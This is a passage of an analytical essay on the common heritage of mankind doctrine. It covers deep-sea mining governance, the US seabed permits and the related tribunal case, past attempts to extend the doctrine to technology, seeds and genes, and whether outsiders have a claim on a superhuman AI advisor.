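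Attending meetings costs far more than membership. Developing countries rely on a voluntary fund to send their experts to the Finance Committee and to the Legal and Technical Commission, which reviews applications. That fund was empty at the end of March 2026. Hong (2026) observes in *Beyond the Mining Code* that common heritage will mean little in practice if many members have a formal say but lack the expertise to take part on comparable terms.

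Even members who attend often cannot get their way, because the Assembly tries to decide by consensus. UNCLOS prescribes a general review of the regime every five years, but the last one was a decade ago. In July 2026 the African Group, Brazil and many European states wanted to start another. China, Japan, India and Russia said it would take time and money away from the mining rules, and the Assembly postponed it until 2027, as it had the year before.

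### The unfinished mining rules

The Authority has had rules for exploring for nodules since 2000 and has been drafting rules for mining them since 2014. In June 2021 Nauru invoked a clause of the 1994 Agreement that lets a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract require the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must consider applications anyway. The deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules still in draft.

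In July 2026 the Council worked through another revision of the text and moved closer to agreement on effective control and on protecting whistle-blowers. Many issues remain unsettled, including how much harm to the sea floor is acceptable, how to price it, who will inspect the mines and how to share the proceeds. According to Hong, the Council agreed on 24 July on a roadmap for the remaining work. Nauru (Naoero in the meeting record) complained that there was still no deadline. "A process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one," its delegate said. Many contractors are spending much less on exploration than they had planned, and they blame the lack of rules.

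A growing number of states support the delay. By the end of the July session, 46 countries, more than a quarter of the membership, wanted a moratorium or precautionary pause on commercial mining. Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of the Congo joined them during the session, and Malawi had joined shortly before. Malawi had also asked for a better way to share the proceeds, so a state can want a share of the mining and still want it to wait.

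Supporters of a pause argue that leaving the minerals in place also serves mankind. Surangel Whipps, the president of Palau, told the Assembly that patience is wise when the uncertainty is profound and the damage may be irreversible. Guatemala's delegate doubted that anyone could work out whether the income would cover the cost of the harm. The International Union for Conservation of Nature reported that possible mining threatens with extinction 62 per cent of the molluscs it has assessed that live only at hydrothermal vents. Nodules grow only a few millimetres in a million years, so later generations could not replace any that are mined now, but they could still decide to mine if this generation waits.

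Nauru replied that neither UNCLOS nor the 1994 Agreement provides for a pause, and that caution does not justify an indefinite ban. Japan and Uganda also stressed that the rules are meant to let mining go ahead. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban, since the drafters of Part XI plainly expected mining and built the benefits around it. It is a weaker argument against a delay, because UNCLOS also requires the Authority to protect the marine environment effectively and sets no date by which mining must begin.

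Waiting also looks better for most states without mining companies, based on the economic estimates. In the example of a single mine, a year's delay would cost Fiji a few thousand dollars. It would also spare the Democratic Republic of the Congo competition for its copper and cobalt. Sponsors such as Nauru and Tonga, which are relying on particular companies, have the most to lose from a delay. Countries that import metals would also miss out on any fall in prices. The Council will return to the rules in 2027, when the Finance Committee is due to present its comparison of direct payments and the Common Heritage Fund.

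## Can a state that rejects the doctrine be bound by it?

While the Authority's members were still arguing over their mining rules, the United States moved to license mining on its own. On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, directing federal agencies to speed up licences and permits for mining the seabed beyond national jurisdiction under the seabed mining act that Congress passed in 1980. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied for two exploration licences and a commercial recovery permit in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, where its sister companies Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining hold contracts from the Authority.

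Until then the United States had stayed outside the treaty but had not mined. If it may now take nodules as it likes, the common heritage principle protects non-contributors only against states that have agreed to be bound by it.

### The American applications

The Pulitzer Center reported that the company's first application for a recovery permit covered 25,160 square kilometres and probably overlapped with the 150,000 square kilometres that the company's subsidiaries hold from the Authority. Other companies have since applied. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, a Mongabay analysis that The Maritime Executive published in October 2026, reports that companies hold or are seeking American rights over an area of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone about half as large as the one the Authority has designated for mining there. Most of these companies applied within the previous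 eighteen months, whereas the Authority has been issuing contracts for twenty-five years.

Some of the American claims overlap with one another, and some overlap with sites the Authority has already contracted out. The claims also cover about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved areas, more than half of the largest exploration area the Authority allows a single contractor. Access to reserved areas is nearly all the Enterprise can offer a partner, and a company that mined one under an American permit would owe the Enterprise nothing.

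The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) decides on the applications. It certified The Metals Company's exploration application in 2026, a step short of granting a licence, and two conservation groups sued on 30 September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) sets out their complaint that NOAA withheld studies and other documents the public was entitled to see. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on both the licence and the recovery permit by mid-December, according to a Reuters report in Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, two of which Lockheed Martin still holds, but it had never issued a recovery permit when Trump signed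 the order.

The leases that the administration awarded in November 2026 don't test the common heritage principle, because they cover US federal waters and UNCLOS itself gives coastal states the minerals in their own continental shelf. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of these waters.

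### The case that the principle binds everyone

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so UNCLOS alone can't bind the United States. International law has a second source, custom. A rule becomes custom when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it, and it then binds even states that never signed a treaty containing it.

Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, responded to the order by saying that no state, even one that is not a party to UNCLOS, may exploit the Area outside it. *A New Liability Frontier?*, the Völkerrechtsblog article, reports that nearly forty states supported her and that most lawyers consider the principle customary law. The European Commission agreed with her, and China called the American move a violation of international law, according to *The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining*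 (2025), a note in the American Society of International Law's journal. The states that supported her make up less than a quarter of the Authority's membership, but the others have not backed the United States either. The American allies that once had similar mining laws have all joined the Convention. No other government is known to accept applications to mine in international waters on its own authority.

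American conduct also weakens the argument that the United States is not bound by the doctrine. Derrig and Hassanali (2025) point out in *Understanding Executive Order 14285* that the 1980 act names the common heritage principle and calls for a treaty to define it. The United States then took part in the Authority's work as an observer for decades. As late as July 2024, its delegation told the Assembly that it looked forward to contributing to the Authority's success.

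A separate argument rests on the American signature on the 1994 Agreement. Under article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose until it makes clear that it won't ratify. The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention, but it has long accepted much of it as custom. It has never announced that it won't ratify the 1994 Agreement, so Derrig and Hassanali think the duty arguably still applies. The government could probably end the duty with a letter, as it did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which President Clinton had signed.

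### The American answer

The executive order does not mention international law or the Authority, but lawyers could build a strong defence from positions the United States has held since the 1970s. In 1970 the United States supported the phrase "common heritage of mankind" only as a term for a treaty to define. It later voted against the treaty, and in 1983 it accepted the treaty's navigation rules but not its seabed regime. Lawyers could argue that a state that has explicitly accepted only part of a treaty should not be bound by the rest.

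The defence could also challenge the evidence that the doctrine has become customary law. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice considered whether a treaty rule on dividing the seabed had become custom. It gave little weight to the conduct of states that had joined the treaty, since they might only have been following the treaty. Nearly every state that has refrained from mining outside the Authority is a party to UNCLOS. None of them had much commercial reason to mine either, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they thought the law required.

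I think the strongest American argument concerns what the customary rule contains.

Suppose custom forbids any state to own the seabed and requires miners to share the benefits. The United States disclaimed sovereignty over the ocean floor in the 1980 act, and Trump's order asks for a report on a possible international benefit-sharing mechanism. Derrig and Hassanali read that request as possible groundwork for reviving the argument that the principle has no clear legal content. The Völkerrechtsblog post argues that the United States would be breaking the law if it kept all the proceeds, but accepts that the country could in theory meet a customary duty to share through its own fund or scheme. A customary duty to get a contract from the Authority in Jamaica is harder to establish, because the Authority exists only by treaty.

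Finally, an American lawyer might concede that the whole regime is custom but claim an exemption for the United States as a persistent objector, a state that is not bound by a rule because it objected clearly and consistently while the rule was forming. In the early 1980s the United States was an obvious candidate. It voted no, issued its own licences and organised other industrial states to do the same. After 1994 it signed the revised terms, was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998 and, apart from renewing old licences, left licensing to the Authority. Derrig and Hassanali conclude that it did not persistently object to the Authority's work. This defence is therefore weaker than the one about content, which doesn't depend on thirty years of consistent protest.

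The political case has more to do with China and delay. A January 2026 memo from the House Committee on Natural Resources described China as racing to dominate deep-sea mining and holding more exploration licences than any other country. The United States cannot sponsor a company for one of those licences because only parties to UNCLOS can, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*. The Authority has also missed target dates for its mining rules in 2020, 2023 and 2025. Gerard Barron, who runs The Metals Company, said member states "cannot have it both ways" by breaching UNCLOS themselves and then acting shocked when his company looked elsewhere.

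These complaints explain the policy better than they justify it legally. The United States could sponsor companies and take a permanent seat on the Council if the Senate approved UNCLOS. A government outside the treaty is also poorly placed to complain that its members have broken it. Barron has better grounds to complain, since his subsidiaries hold contracts under it.

Most of the legal evidence favours the states objecting to the American order, though more clearly on ownership and benefit-sharing than on the Authority's exclusive right to license. Derrig and Hassanali point out that no court is likely to settle the matter. The United States no longer lets other countries take it to the International Court of Justice as of right, and because it is not a party to UNCLOS, nobody can sue it under the treaty without its agreement.

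### What an American permit is worth abroad

Whether or not the doctrine binds the United States, the Authority's 172 members have their own obligations. Article 137 forbids them to recognise rights acquired outside Part XI to the Area's minerals, so they could not lawfully recognise a company's title to nodules it raised under an American permit.

In the 1980s the "mini-treaty" among industrial states dealt with this problem, because its members respected one another's licences and controlled most of the technology and many of the customers. Derrig and Hassanali stress that this arrangement no longer exists, so an American permit now gives a miner no protection against a company from another country working the same site. They also expect the miner to have trouble finding finance and buyers.

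Doubt over title could make a profitable mine lose money. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to build a mine that sells $400 million worth of metal a year and has annual running costs of $220 million. At 8 per cent interest, it pays its lenders $80 million a year and keeps $100 million. If the doubt leads lenders to demand 15 per cent and buyers to demand a 10 per cent discount, interest rises to $150 million, sales fall by $40 million and the company loses $10 million a year. Washington could offset the loss by lending at a low rate or buying the metal for a stockpile, and it might do so for strategic reasons even if the mine never made a profit.

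Other governments could also undo the effect by copying the United States. According to the note in the American Society's journal, a US permit might push the Authority to finish its rules sooner, in case other countries fear being left behind and go ahead alone. If several did, they could recognise one another's permits again, and each of them would weaken the claim that the principle is customary law.

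### The Authority's inquiry

The Authority has no power over the United States, but it has contracts with two of The Metals Company's subsidiaries. In July 2025 the Council asked for an inquiry into whether any contractors were failing to act within the multilateral framework. The secretary-general wrote to all 21 contractors in January 2026, and every one replied that it had nothing to report. Nauru Ocean Resources, one of the two subsidiaries, added that the inquiry was unlawful.

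The Legal and Technical Commission then picked out two contractors, the Nauru and Tonga companies, for closer attention. *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), an order from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, reproduces the three questions the Nauru company received in March. The Commission asked whether the company had done or planned anything that might help someone appropriate part of the Area outside UNCLOS, whether it had acted inconsistently with its contract, and whether it had shared its exploration data with outsiders.

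The company asked for the procedure and the legal basis of the questions. The Commission's chair replied that she couldn't answer until the members next met. In June both companies brought the first contested cases in the history of the Tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, which hears disputes over mining in the Area. The Nauru company's fifteen-year contract would expire on 22 July, and it had applied for an extension.

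### What the Chamber decided in July 2026

The Chamber gave its orders on 18 July, before hearing full argument on the merits. The companies had asked it to suspend the inquiry, block any findings, and keep the inquiry from harming the application for an extension. The Chamber granted none of these requests. It unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process in both the inquiry and the extension, and to explain its questions well enough for the companies to answer them. It also told both sides to cooperate and not to aggravate the dispute.

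The Authority had argued that the Chamber could not hear the case because Article 189 of UNCLOS bars the judges from reviewing how the Authority uses its discretion, which the Authority believed covered its choice of whom to question. The Chamber provisionally found that the Authority has discretion over whether to investigate, but must investigate fairly if it does. The judges have yet to make a final decision on jurisdiction, or to decide whether the Authority treated the companies unfairly and whether the companies broke their contracts. They did not rule on the legality of American permits, and the United States was not a party.

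Both sides invoked the common heritage principle. Counsel for the Nauru company told the judges that its contract had made Pardo's vision a reality. The Authority asked them to safeguard the multilateral framework. The Chamber said that the principle determines the legal status of the Area and guides the interpretation of every rule about it. It added that a contractor has no independent title to the resources, only the rights that its contract and the treaty allow. If that view holds, the Nauru company has nothing it could pass to an American sister company.

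The Metals Company (2026) welcomed the orders as protecting its subsidiaries' rights, while Greenpeace Canada (2026) presented them as a refusal to stop the investigation. Both readings are accurate but incomplete. Antsygina (2026) reports in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that within days the Council extended the Nauru company's contract by five years. The Tonga company's contract expires on 11 January 2027.

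The hardest question at the merits stage is whether the Authority can hold one subsidiary responsible for what another does. Company law treats the two as separate persons, linked only through their parent. Judge Kittichaisaree wrote in a declaration that the Chamber could consider at that stage whether the arrangement is "an evasion of treaty obligations". If it is, the Authority could suspend or end the contracts for serious, persistent and wilful violations. That would matter much less to a company with an American permit for the same seabed than to one that still needed the Authority's approval to mine.

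Nauru and Tonga have some leverage too, because a private company needs a sponsoring state. But they rely on the company for their own place in the industry, so they are unlikely to withdraw their support.

### An advisory opinion

The Assembly or the Council could also ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion, which needs no defendant and therefore no American consent. In 2011, after Nauru had raised the question, the Chamber gave the Council an advisory opinion on what sponsoring states must do to supervise their companies.

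An advisory opinion that the common heritage principle binds non-parties would not bind the United States, but it could still matter to lenders and insurers, who would have an authoritative statement about title instead of a disagreement among lawyers. The judges could more easily say what article 137 requires of members, for instance whether a government must stop a smelter on its territory from buying the ore. The article forbids recognition but doesn't mention inspections, seizures or import bans. The risk for the Authority is that the judges find that customary law requires less than its secretary-general has asserted.

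### Measures borrowed from fishing

High-seas fishing raises a similar problem, because ships from countries outside the regional organisations that set catch limits can ignore those limits. Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, proposes treating mining outside the Authority as governments now treat illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing. Members would close their ports to the ore, restrict trade in the metal and limit subsidies. The outsider would not have to consent, since each state would be acting in its own ports and markets.

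The evidence from fishing is mixed. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, governments inspect foreign fishing vessels and can turn them away. *Leveraging port state measures to combat illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing* (2025) used satellite data to track ships on the high seas. As more countries joined, ships had to travel further to reach a port outside the agreement, and more fishing effort shifted to ports in member countries or the ships' home countries. But 66 per cent of port visits were by domestic fleets, which the agreement was not designed to police.

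Ore would be easier to trace than fish because a mine stays in one place and has to load bulk carriers in the open ocean, and few smelters can process nodules. But refined nickel from nodules looks like any other nickel, so members would have to act before or at the smelter. Another difficulty is that the sponsoring state, the ship's flag state and the state where the ore lands may all be different, and the Pew Charitable Trusts (2024) warn that some may not belong to the Authority. An American ship that took its ore to an American smelter would never enter a member's port.

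The United States would find it awkward to object to such measures in principle. Urrutia shows in *Combating Unregulated Fishing Through Unilateral Trade Measures* that the United States and the European Union have used or threatened trade restrictions against countries with no treaty duty to refrain from fishing. Those restrictions had force because both are major markets for fish. If the members restricted imports of American nodules, they would be acting against one of the world's largest economies, which could retaliate with tariffs. Port and market controls would be costly to a mining company that depended on foreign lenders, ships or customers, but would do little to one that could find all three in the United States.

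## Can the doctrine cover things that people make?

The dispute over American permits concerns nodules that nobody made, on a seabed that belongs to no state. By contrast, engineers would build a superhuman advisor, a company would own it, and it would run in data centres on the territory of a state whose courts protect the company's property. A government could therefore accept all of Part XI and still deny that it applies to software.

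Location matters because the common heritage principle supplies a rule where no government has the authority to decide who gets what, as on the deep seabed. Inside a state, the government already has that authority, and outsiders' claims conflict with its sovereignty. Origin matters because a maker has a claim that a finder lacks, and because a rule about sharing can affect whether anyone makes the thing. Seabed nodules exist whatever the Authority charges for them, but a company that expects to give up its advisor may decide not to build one.

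Under the World Heritage Convention of 1972, governments treat the pyramids, which people made, as part of the heritage of mankind as a whole. But article 6 leaves sovereignty and property rights unchanged, so Egypt must protect the pyramids for everyone but keeps the ticket revenue. A claim to a superintelligent advisor would need a stronger doctrine that includes a right of access or shared benefits. Since the 1970s, governments have tried four times to extend that doctrine beyond minerals.

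### Technology as a universal heritage

In November 1975, at talks in UNCTAD, the UN's conference on trade and development, a Brazilian expert acting for the Group of 77 proposed a preamble for an international code on the transfer of technology. Richard Brown's *Changing the Rules* reproduces the text. The code would be legally binding. States would declare that "technology is a part of universal human heritage" and that all countries have a right of access to it. They would also accept a duty to promote the transfer of technology, "whether proprietary or otherwise", on favourable terms. The claim therefore covered patented machines and trade secrets as well as textbook science.

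*Transfer of Technology and Developing Nations* (Blakeney, 1987) cites a 1980 UNCTAD report finding that developing countries held 1 per cent of the world's patents. Foreigners owned 84 per cent of the patents even in the developing countries that had patent systems. Supporters of the code blamed poverty largely on this dependence.

An expert from Japan answered for the industrial states with a draft voluntary code. It treated every transfer as an individual case for which specific rules would often do harm. According to Blakeney, the industrial states did not share the view that they should give up expensive technologies as if they had acquired them wrongfully. He adds that the code itself was much milder than the language about heritage. It consisted mostly of limits on unfair licence terms, like those already in most industrial countries' competition laws.

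By 1980 the heritage claim had gone. In UNCTAD's *Draft international code of conduct on the transfer of technology* (1980), the preamble refers to a right of all peoples "to benefit from the advances and developments in science and technology", and the principles include respect for industrial property rights under national law. UNCTAD's 1985 draft keeps both. A right to benefit is much weaker than a right of access to a common heritage, because even a farmer who buys a better pump at full price benefits from technology.

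The remaining dispute was about licences. Suppose a company licenses a pump design to a factory in Kenya and forbids it to export the pumps. The industrial states would object only if the ban restrained competition in the relevant market, while the Group of 77 would object if it harmed Kenya's development, which it could do even if many companies made pumps. The talks failed on 1 June 1985, and Raghavan (1985) reported from Geneva that they broke down over how far the key provisions should apply to transnational companies.

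Industrial states then pursued their own rules on intellectual property in the world trade talks. The Group of 77's spokesman, Luis Luna of Colombia, told an UNCTAD committee in 1989 that uniform rules were a device to help those states and their companies compete, as Raghavan (1989) reported. Governments adopted the rules anyway in April 1994 as the TRIPS Agreement, which used the competition test. In UNCTAD's *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995), the organisation's secretary-general concluded that this had ended the argument and proposed suspending the talks on the code, which governments never adopted. In July 1994 governments had also removed the compulsory sale of technology from the seabed regime, so within four months developing states lost the claim to technology in both the trade and seabed rules.

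Supporters of the principle also tried to extend it to data. Borgese (1978), in *Expanding the Common Heritage*, took up a suggestion by the Dutch delegate Willem Riphagen that information gathered by satellites about the Earth should count as common heritage. In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on satellite observation that gave a photographed country access to the data without discrimination and at a reasonable cost, but no share in the data itself.

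### Seeds and the lines breeders were still working on

The boldest text is *Resolution 8/83*, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted in 1983. It set up a non-binding undertaking based on the "universally accepted principle that plant genetic resources are a heritage of ..." and should therefore be available without restriction. Its definition of these resources included wild plants and landraces, the old varieties that farmers had developed over centuries. It also included "elite and current breeders' lines", meaning plants that seed companies were still developing.

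Those five words were a claim to things that identifiable owners had made, and they responded to a real grievance. For decades, collectors had taken landraces from fields in poor countries without paying, because landraces were understood to belong to everybody. Companies in rich countries then bred the useful traits into new varieties and sold them under exclusive rights. Developing states wanted one rule for both the raw material and the product.

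The principle was never universally accepted. Eight industrial countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, recorded reservations. UPOV, the union of states that grant breeders exclusive rights in new varieties, listed the controversial provisions as the article on heritage, the definition and the article on handing over samples. *Origin of the concept in FAO* traces these disputes to the negotiations.

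FAO members then weakened the claim in three resolutions annexed to the *International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources*. In 1989 they agreed that breeders' exclusive rights were compatible with the undertaking and that free access need not mean free of charge. In a second resolution that year they recognised "Farmers' Rights", a debt to the farmers who had conserved and improved the seeds, but set no payment. In 1991 they agreed that states have sovereign rights over their plant genetic resources, and that developers may decide whether to share breeders' lines still under development.

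Developing states had good reason to support the turn to sovereignty, because they gained little by giving away seeds if companies would not share the varieties bred from them. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 extended state sovereignty to genetic resources in general. A state may now require its consent, and usually a payment, before anyone collects genetic material on its territory.

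Sovereignty suits a rare medicinal plant better than it suits wheat, since a modern wheat variety can have dozens of ancestors from many countries and a breeder can hardly bargain with all those countries. In November 2001 governments therefore adopted a treaty that pools 64 food and forage crops, including wheat, rice and potatoes but not soybeans or tomatoes. Anyone who takes a sample signs a standard contract and may not claim exclusive rights over the material in the form received. A company that breeds a new variety from a sample, and stops others from using the variety for further breeding, must pay 0.77 per cent of sales into a fund for farmers' projects.

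The seed pool is the best example of a working commons in things that people have partly made. A company that breeds a new variety from the pool keeps the finished variety and pays for the exclusive right to it. Developers can decide whether to share material they are still developing. The pool's income has been small, partly because breeding a new variety takes a decade or more. The first compulsory payment, about $119,000, came from a Dutch vegetable breeder in 2018.

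Bred plant material became a shared resource where its holders agreed. In October 1994, twelve international crop-research centres signed agreements with FAO to hold their seed collections in trust for the international community. Governments and foundations had funded the collections from the start, so no shareholders lost anything.

### The human genome

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration on the human genome in November 1997. Article 1 describes the genome as the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense". An earlier draft had called it the common heritage of humanity without that qualification. The unqualified phrase was awkward because every person carries a copy of the genome, and few would want their copy managed collectively.

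The rest of the declaration keeps quite closely to the distinction between things found and things made. Under article 4, the genome "in its natural state" may not give rise to financial gains. That doesn't cover a drug or test based on a gene, and companies were already patenting isolated genes when the declaration appeared. Article 12 promises everyone the benefits of advances in genetics, but the declaration doesn't bind states and has no mechanism for delivering those benefits.

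The US Supreme Court later drew a similar line between found and made things without relying on heritage. Myriad Genetics held patents on two genes whose mutations raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In June 2013 the Court held that nobody can patent a gene merely by isolating it from the body, but that a company can patent a DNA copy that its laboratory has synthesised without the non-coding parts.

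The human genome sequence is open to everyone mainly because the scientists who produced it decided that it should be. Leaders of the publicly funded Human Genome Project met in Bermuda in 1996 and agreed to release new stretches of sequence within 24 hours. They did this a year before the declaration, which would not have required them to.

### Genes from the high seas

Marine genetic resources gave the Group of 77 its best opportunity to apply the doctrine, because the organisms live outside any state's jurisdiction. In April 2017 Luis Ona Garces of Ecuador, speaking for the group and China, said the common heritage principle must underpin the new rules, according to IPS's *G77 Calls for Access & Benefit-Sharing of Marine Genetic Resources* (2017). The rival principle was the freedom of the high seas, under which a laboratory may keep a sponge it collects, study it and patent what it makes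 from the sponge.

The high seas treaty that governments adopted in June 2023 lists both principles without ranking them. It also applies to digital sequence information, the genetic code of an organism stored as data, which matters because a company may never need the organism. Suppose a research ship collects a microbe in international waters, and a laboratory reads its genes and posts the sequence in a public database. A detergent maker can then download the file and use it to manufacture an enzyme. The microbe occurs naturally, but the laboratory made the data and the company made the enzyme.

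Under the treaty, no state may claim the microbe. The researchers must give notice of the collection and make the samples and data available in repositories and databases. The company may still patent its enzyme, but the parties can decide to charge for commercial use, for instance by taking a percentage of sales. Until they decide, the developed countries that have joined pay in place of the companies that use the genes. Each pays into a special fund an amount equal to half its contribution to the treaty's budget.

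Rometius and Wang (2025), in *Unlocking the global commons*, welcome the treaty's inclusion of data but find its common heritage clause too abstract to constrain anyone. The treaty doesn't define the elements of the principle or provide a formula for allocating benefits. Developing states treat the principle as customary law, while developed states treat it as a matter of treaty. Rometius and Wang also think it unrealistic to expect companies to share advanced biotechnology freely. They propose a charge that grows in stages. Researchers would work freely at first, and common heritage rules would apply more fully as a product neared the market. This would keep early research cheap, but outsiders would have to wait for products that may never arrive.

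The Cali Fund applies a similar idea to genetic data from inside states. Once a sequence is in a public database, it is hard to say which country should be paid for its use, so in November 2024 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to ask companies for a share of their income instead. They launched the fund in February 2025. Large companies in industries that depend on genetic data, such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, should pay 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. The list also covers AI services that use such data. At least half the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

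The decision uses the word "should", so it does not oblige any company to pay, although a government may write the rates into its own law. The first contribution the fund announced, in late 2025, was $1,000 from a start-up called TierraViva AI.

### Five things that outsiders might claim

"AI as common heritage" could refer to at least five different things, and the four precedents bear on them very unevenly.

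| Object | What it consists of | Does one person's use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and data | The books, research, code and records used in training | No |
| The system | The trained model and the machines it runs on | Not for a copied model; yes for the machines |
| Answering capacity | The questions the machines can handle in a day | Yes |
| Answers | A proof, a diagnosis, a negotiating plan | Usually not, but some lose value once others have them |
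| Income | What customers pay the owner | Yes |

An owner can give away an answer and keep the system that found it. For example, a company whose unreleased model solves a famous problem in mathematics could post the proof online but let nobody else use the model.

A mathematician in Dakar could then read, check and teach that proof on the same terms as one in Boston, but she could not put her own problem to the model. The company would have chosen the question, supplied the computing time and decided to publish. If it had kept the proof secret, no rule of international law would have entitled her to see it. Like the human genome sequence, the proof would become everyone's because the people who held it released it.

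Many valuable answers will be ones that their holders want to keep others from using. A trade negotiator wants advice that the other side doesn't have, and publishing it would destroy most of its value. A company that gets the formula for a new drug will want a patent. Courts in the United States and Britain have held that only a human can be an inventor, so if no person contributed enough to an invention, the company may be unable to patent it. That could help outsiders, but it also gives the company a reason to keep the method secret.

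Answering capacity is most like the seabed nodules, because it can run out. If the machines can handle 100 million hard questions a day and eight billion people want to ask one, each person gets a turn every 80 days. Someone has to decide who goes first, and at present the owner does. The nearest precedent for a right to some of this capacity is the Enterprise's right to buy mining technology, which governments abolished before anyone used it. The satellite principles offer a weaker precedent, a right to buy data at a reasonable cost and without discrimination.

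The four precedents give outsiders the least support for claims to the system itself. In 1975 the Group of 77 claimed proprietary technology outright, but the 1980 draft did not include that claim. In 1983 developing states won a text that covered breeders' unfinished lines, but within eight years they agreed to leave those lines to the developers. An unreleased model is in much the same position as a breeder's unfinished line, except that its owner can use it while keeping it under development indefinitely.

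Training data resembles the landraces in that many people contributed to both over a long time, mostly without payment, and companies turned the result into something they could sell. Whether or not this gives the contributors a moral claim, the law has so far given farmers recognition and a modest fund, but no share in the ownership of the new varieties. When developing countries saw that their seeds were treated as common while the varieties bred from them were privately owned, they asserted control over the seeds. AI companies could face the same response from governments, publishers and hospitals that hold data.

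Governments have had more success with claims on income. Under the seed treaty and the Cali Fund, the maker keeps the product and is asked for a percentage of the income from it. If an advisor earned its owner $100 billion a year, the owner would pay $100 million at the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1 per cent, or just over one cent for each person alive. At the seed treaty's 0.77 per cent, the payment would be $770 million, or nearly ten cents each. A much higher rate is conceivable, since the state where the company is based can tax it without any doctrine of common heritage. Other states would still need that state's agreement to receive a share, and money would be a poor substitute for access if the advisor were as useful as the word "superintelligent" suggests.

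### Two proposals for AI

Two academic proposals would apply the principle directly to AI. In one of them, *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle* (2018), Tzimas discusses systems on the way to general or superhuman intelligence, which he thinks may one day count as legal persons. Until then, he would treat both the systems and what they create as global commons, under the common heritage model. He concedes that the existing commons are spaces, such as the high seas and Antarctica, and that AI "could barely be described as such".

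He argues that a company has no fair claim to a creation that doesn't follow from its original programming. Plant breeding is a counterexample. Breeders irradiate seeds to cause random mutations and keep the plants that turn out well. They don't design the mutations, yet they can own the variety, because the law rewards the work of producing and selecting it. A company that trains a model, runs it and checks the results has done at least as much. He also argues that so consequential a technology is too important to leave to the pursuit of profit. That is a good reason for public control, but a state can regulate a company within its borders without ruling that nobody can own the company's product. Other countries would have a say only if the state also agreed to share that control.

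In *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind*, Khong and Mon (2023) make a more modest proposal to treat the basic components of AI as an intellectual commons, free of intellectual property rights, so that more people can experiment and develop new applications. They draw on open-access and open-data licensing, under which authors already let others reuse their work.

Much depends on what "basic" covers. If it covers only datasets and general methods, the proposal fits what states and scientists have accepted before, since gene sequences and seed samples are open in roughly this way. It would help a university in Nairobi with good programmers and a modest computer much more than a country that wants to consult a superhuman advisor, because training such an advisor also takes enormous computing power. If "basic" also covers trained models, the proposal becomes a claim on the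 system itself and meets the resistance that defeated the Group of 77.

Removing intellectual property rights also wouldn't give outsiders access to what a company keeps secret. A patent requires the owner to publish the invention, and copyright restricts copying by people who already have the work. A company that keeps a model on its own servers needs neither right to exclude others. For outsiders to gain access, the owner would have to be under a duty to disclose the model or answer questions, and waiving legal rights doesn't create that duty.

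The lack of a precedent doesn't make such a duty impossible. Bird recounts a 1969 debate in the UN's seabed committee in which one side objected that "common heritage" was too new to have any legal meaning. The other side replied that every legal concept has no meaning until states adopt it. States gave the phrase a meaning for the seabed because the nodules had no owner to object. To do the same for an advisor, they would need the consent of the state where it runs, and probably a reason for its owner to cooperate.

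## Do those who did not build a superhuman advisor have a claim on it?

The legal precedents for sharing things that people make are mostly weak, so people who did not contribute to the advisor would need a good moral case to persuade states to make new law.

The case for a claim by those who did not build the advisor depends on what they want. They might want to benefit from its existence, to ask it their own questions, or to share in governing it by helping to decide who may use it, at what price and for what purposes.

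A state can benefit from the advisor, have access to it, or have a say in how it is run without having the other two. Suppose the owner uses the advisor to design a malaria vaccine and gives it to Malawi. Malawians benefit, but their health ministry can't ask the advisor how to plan for a cholera outbreak. A paying customer can ask it anything and have no say in how the company runs it. Members of the International Seabed Authority have had votes for three decades but have received no money from mining.

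### The argument from common heritage

Carried over from the seabed, the outsiders' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody may take for exclusive use what belongs to everyone.
2. Accumulated human knowledge belongs to everyone.
3. A company would make a superhuman advisor largely from that knowledge.
4. Whoever turns common inputs into an exclusive good owes everyone else a share.

"Belongs to everyone" can mean that a thing is open to all. Anyone may use Pythagoras's theorem, for example, without paying for it. If knowledge belongs to everyone only in this sense, a company may train a model on it just as a student may learn from it. "Belongs to everyone" can also mean that people own a thing jointly, so that a user needs the others' permission or has to pay them. The ban on exclusive taking follows easily from joint ownership, but it is much less clear that people own knowledge jointly.

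The philosopher Robert Nozick, a prominent defender of strong property rights, pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that believers in collective property must explain how it arises, just as believers in private property must. States answered this for the seabed by agreement, but industrial states refused to make a similar agreement for technology. Some of the material used to train a model also has particular owners, such as novelists with copyrights and hospitals with patient records. A company that takes this material without permission wrongs its owners, but it doesn't follow that it wrongs mankind.

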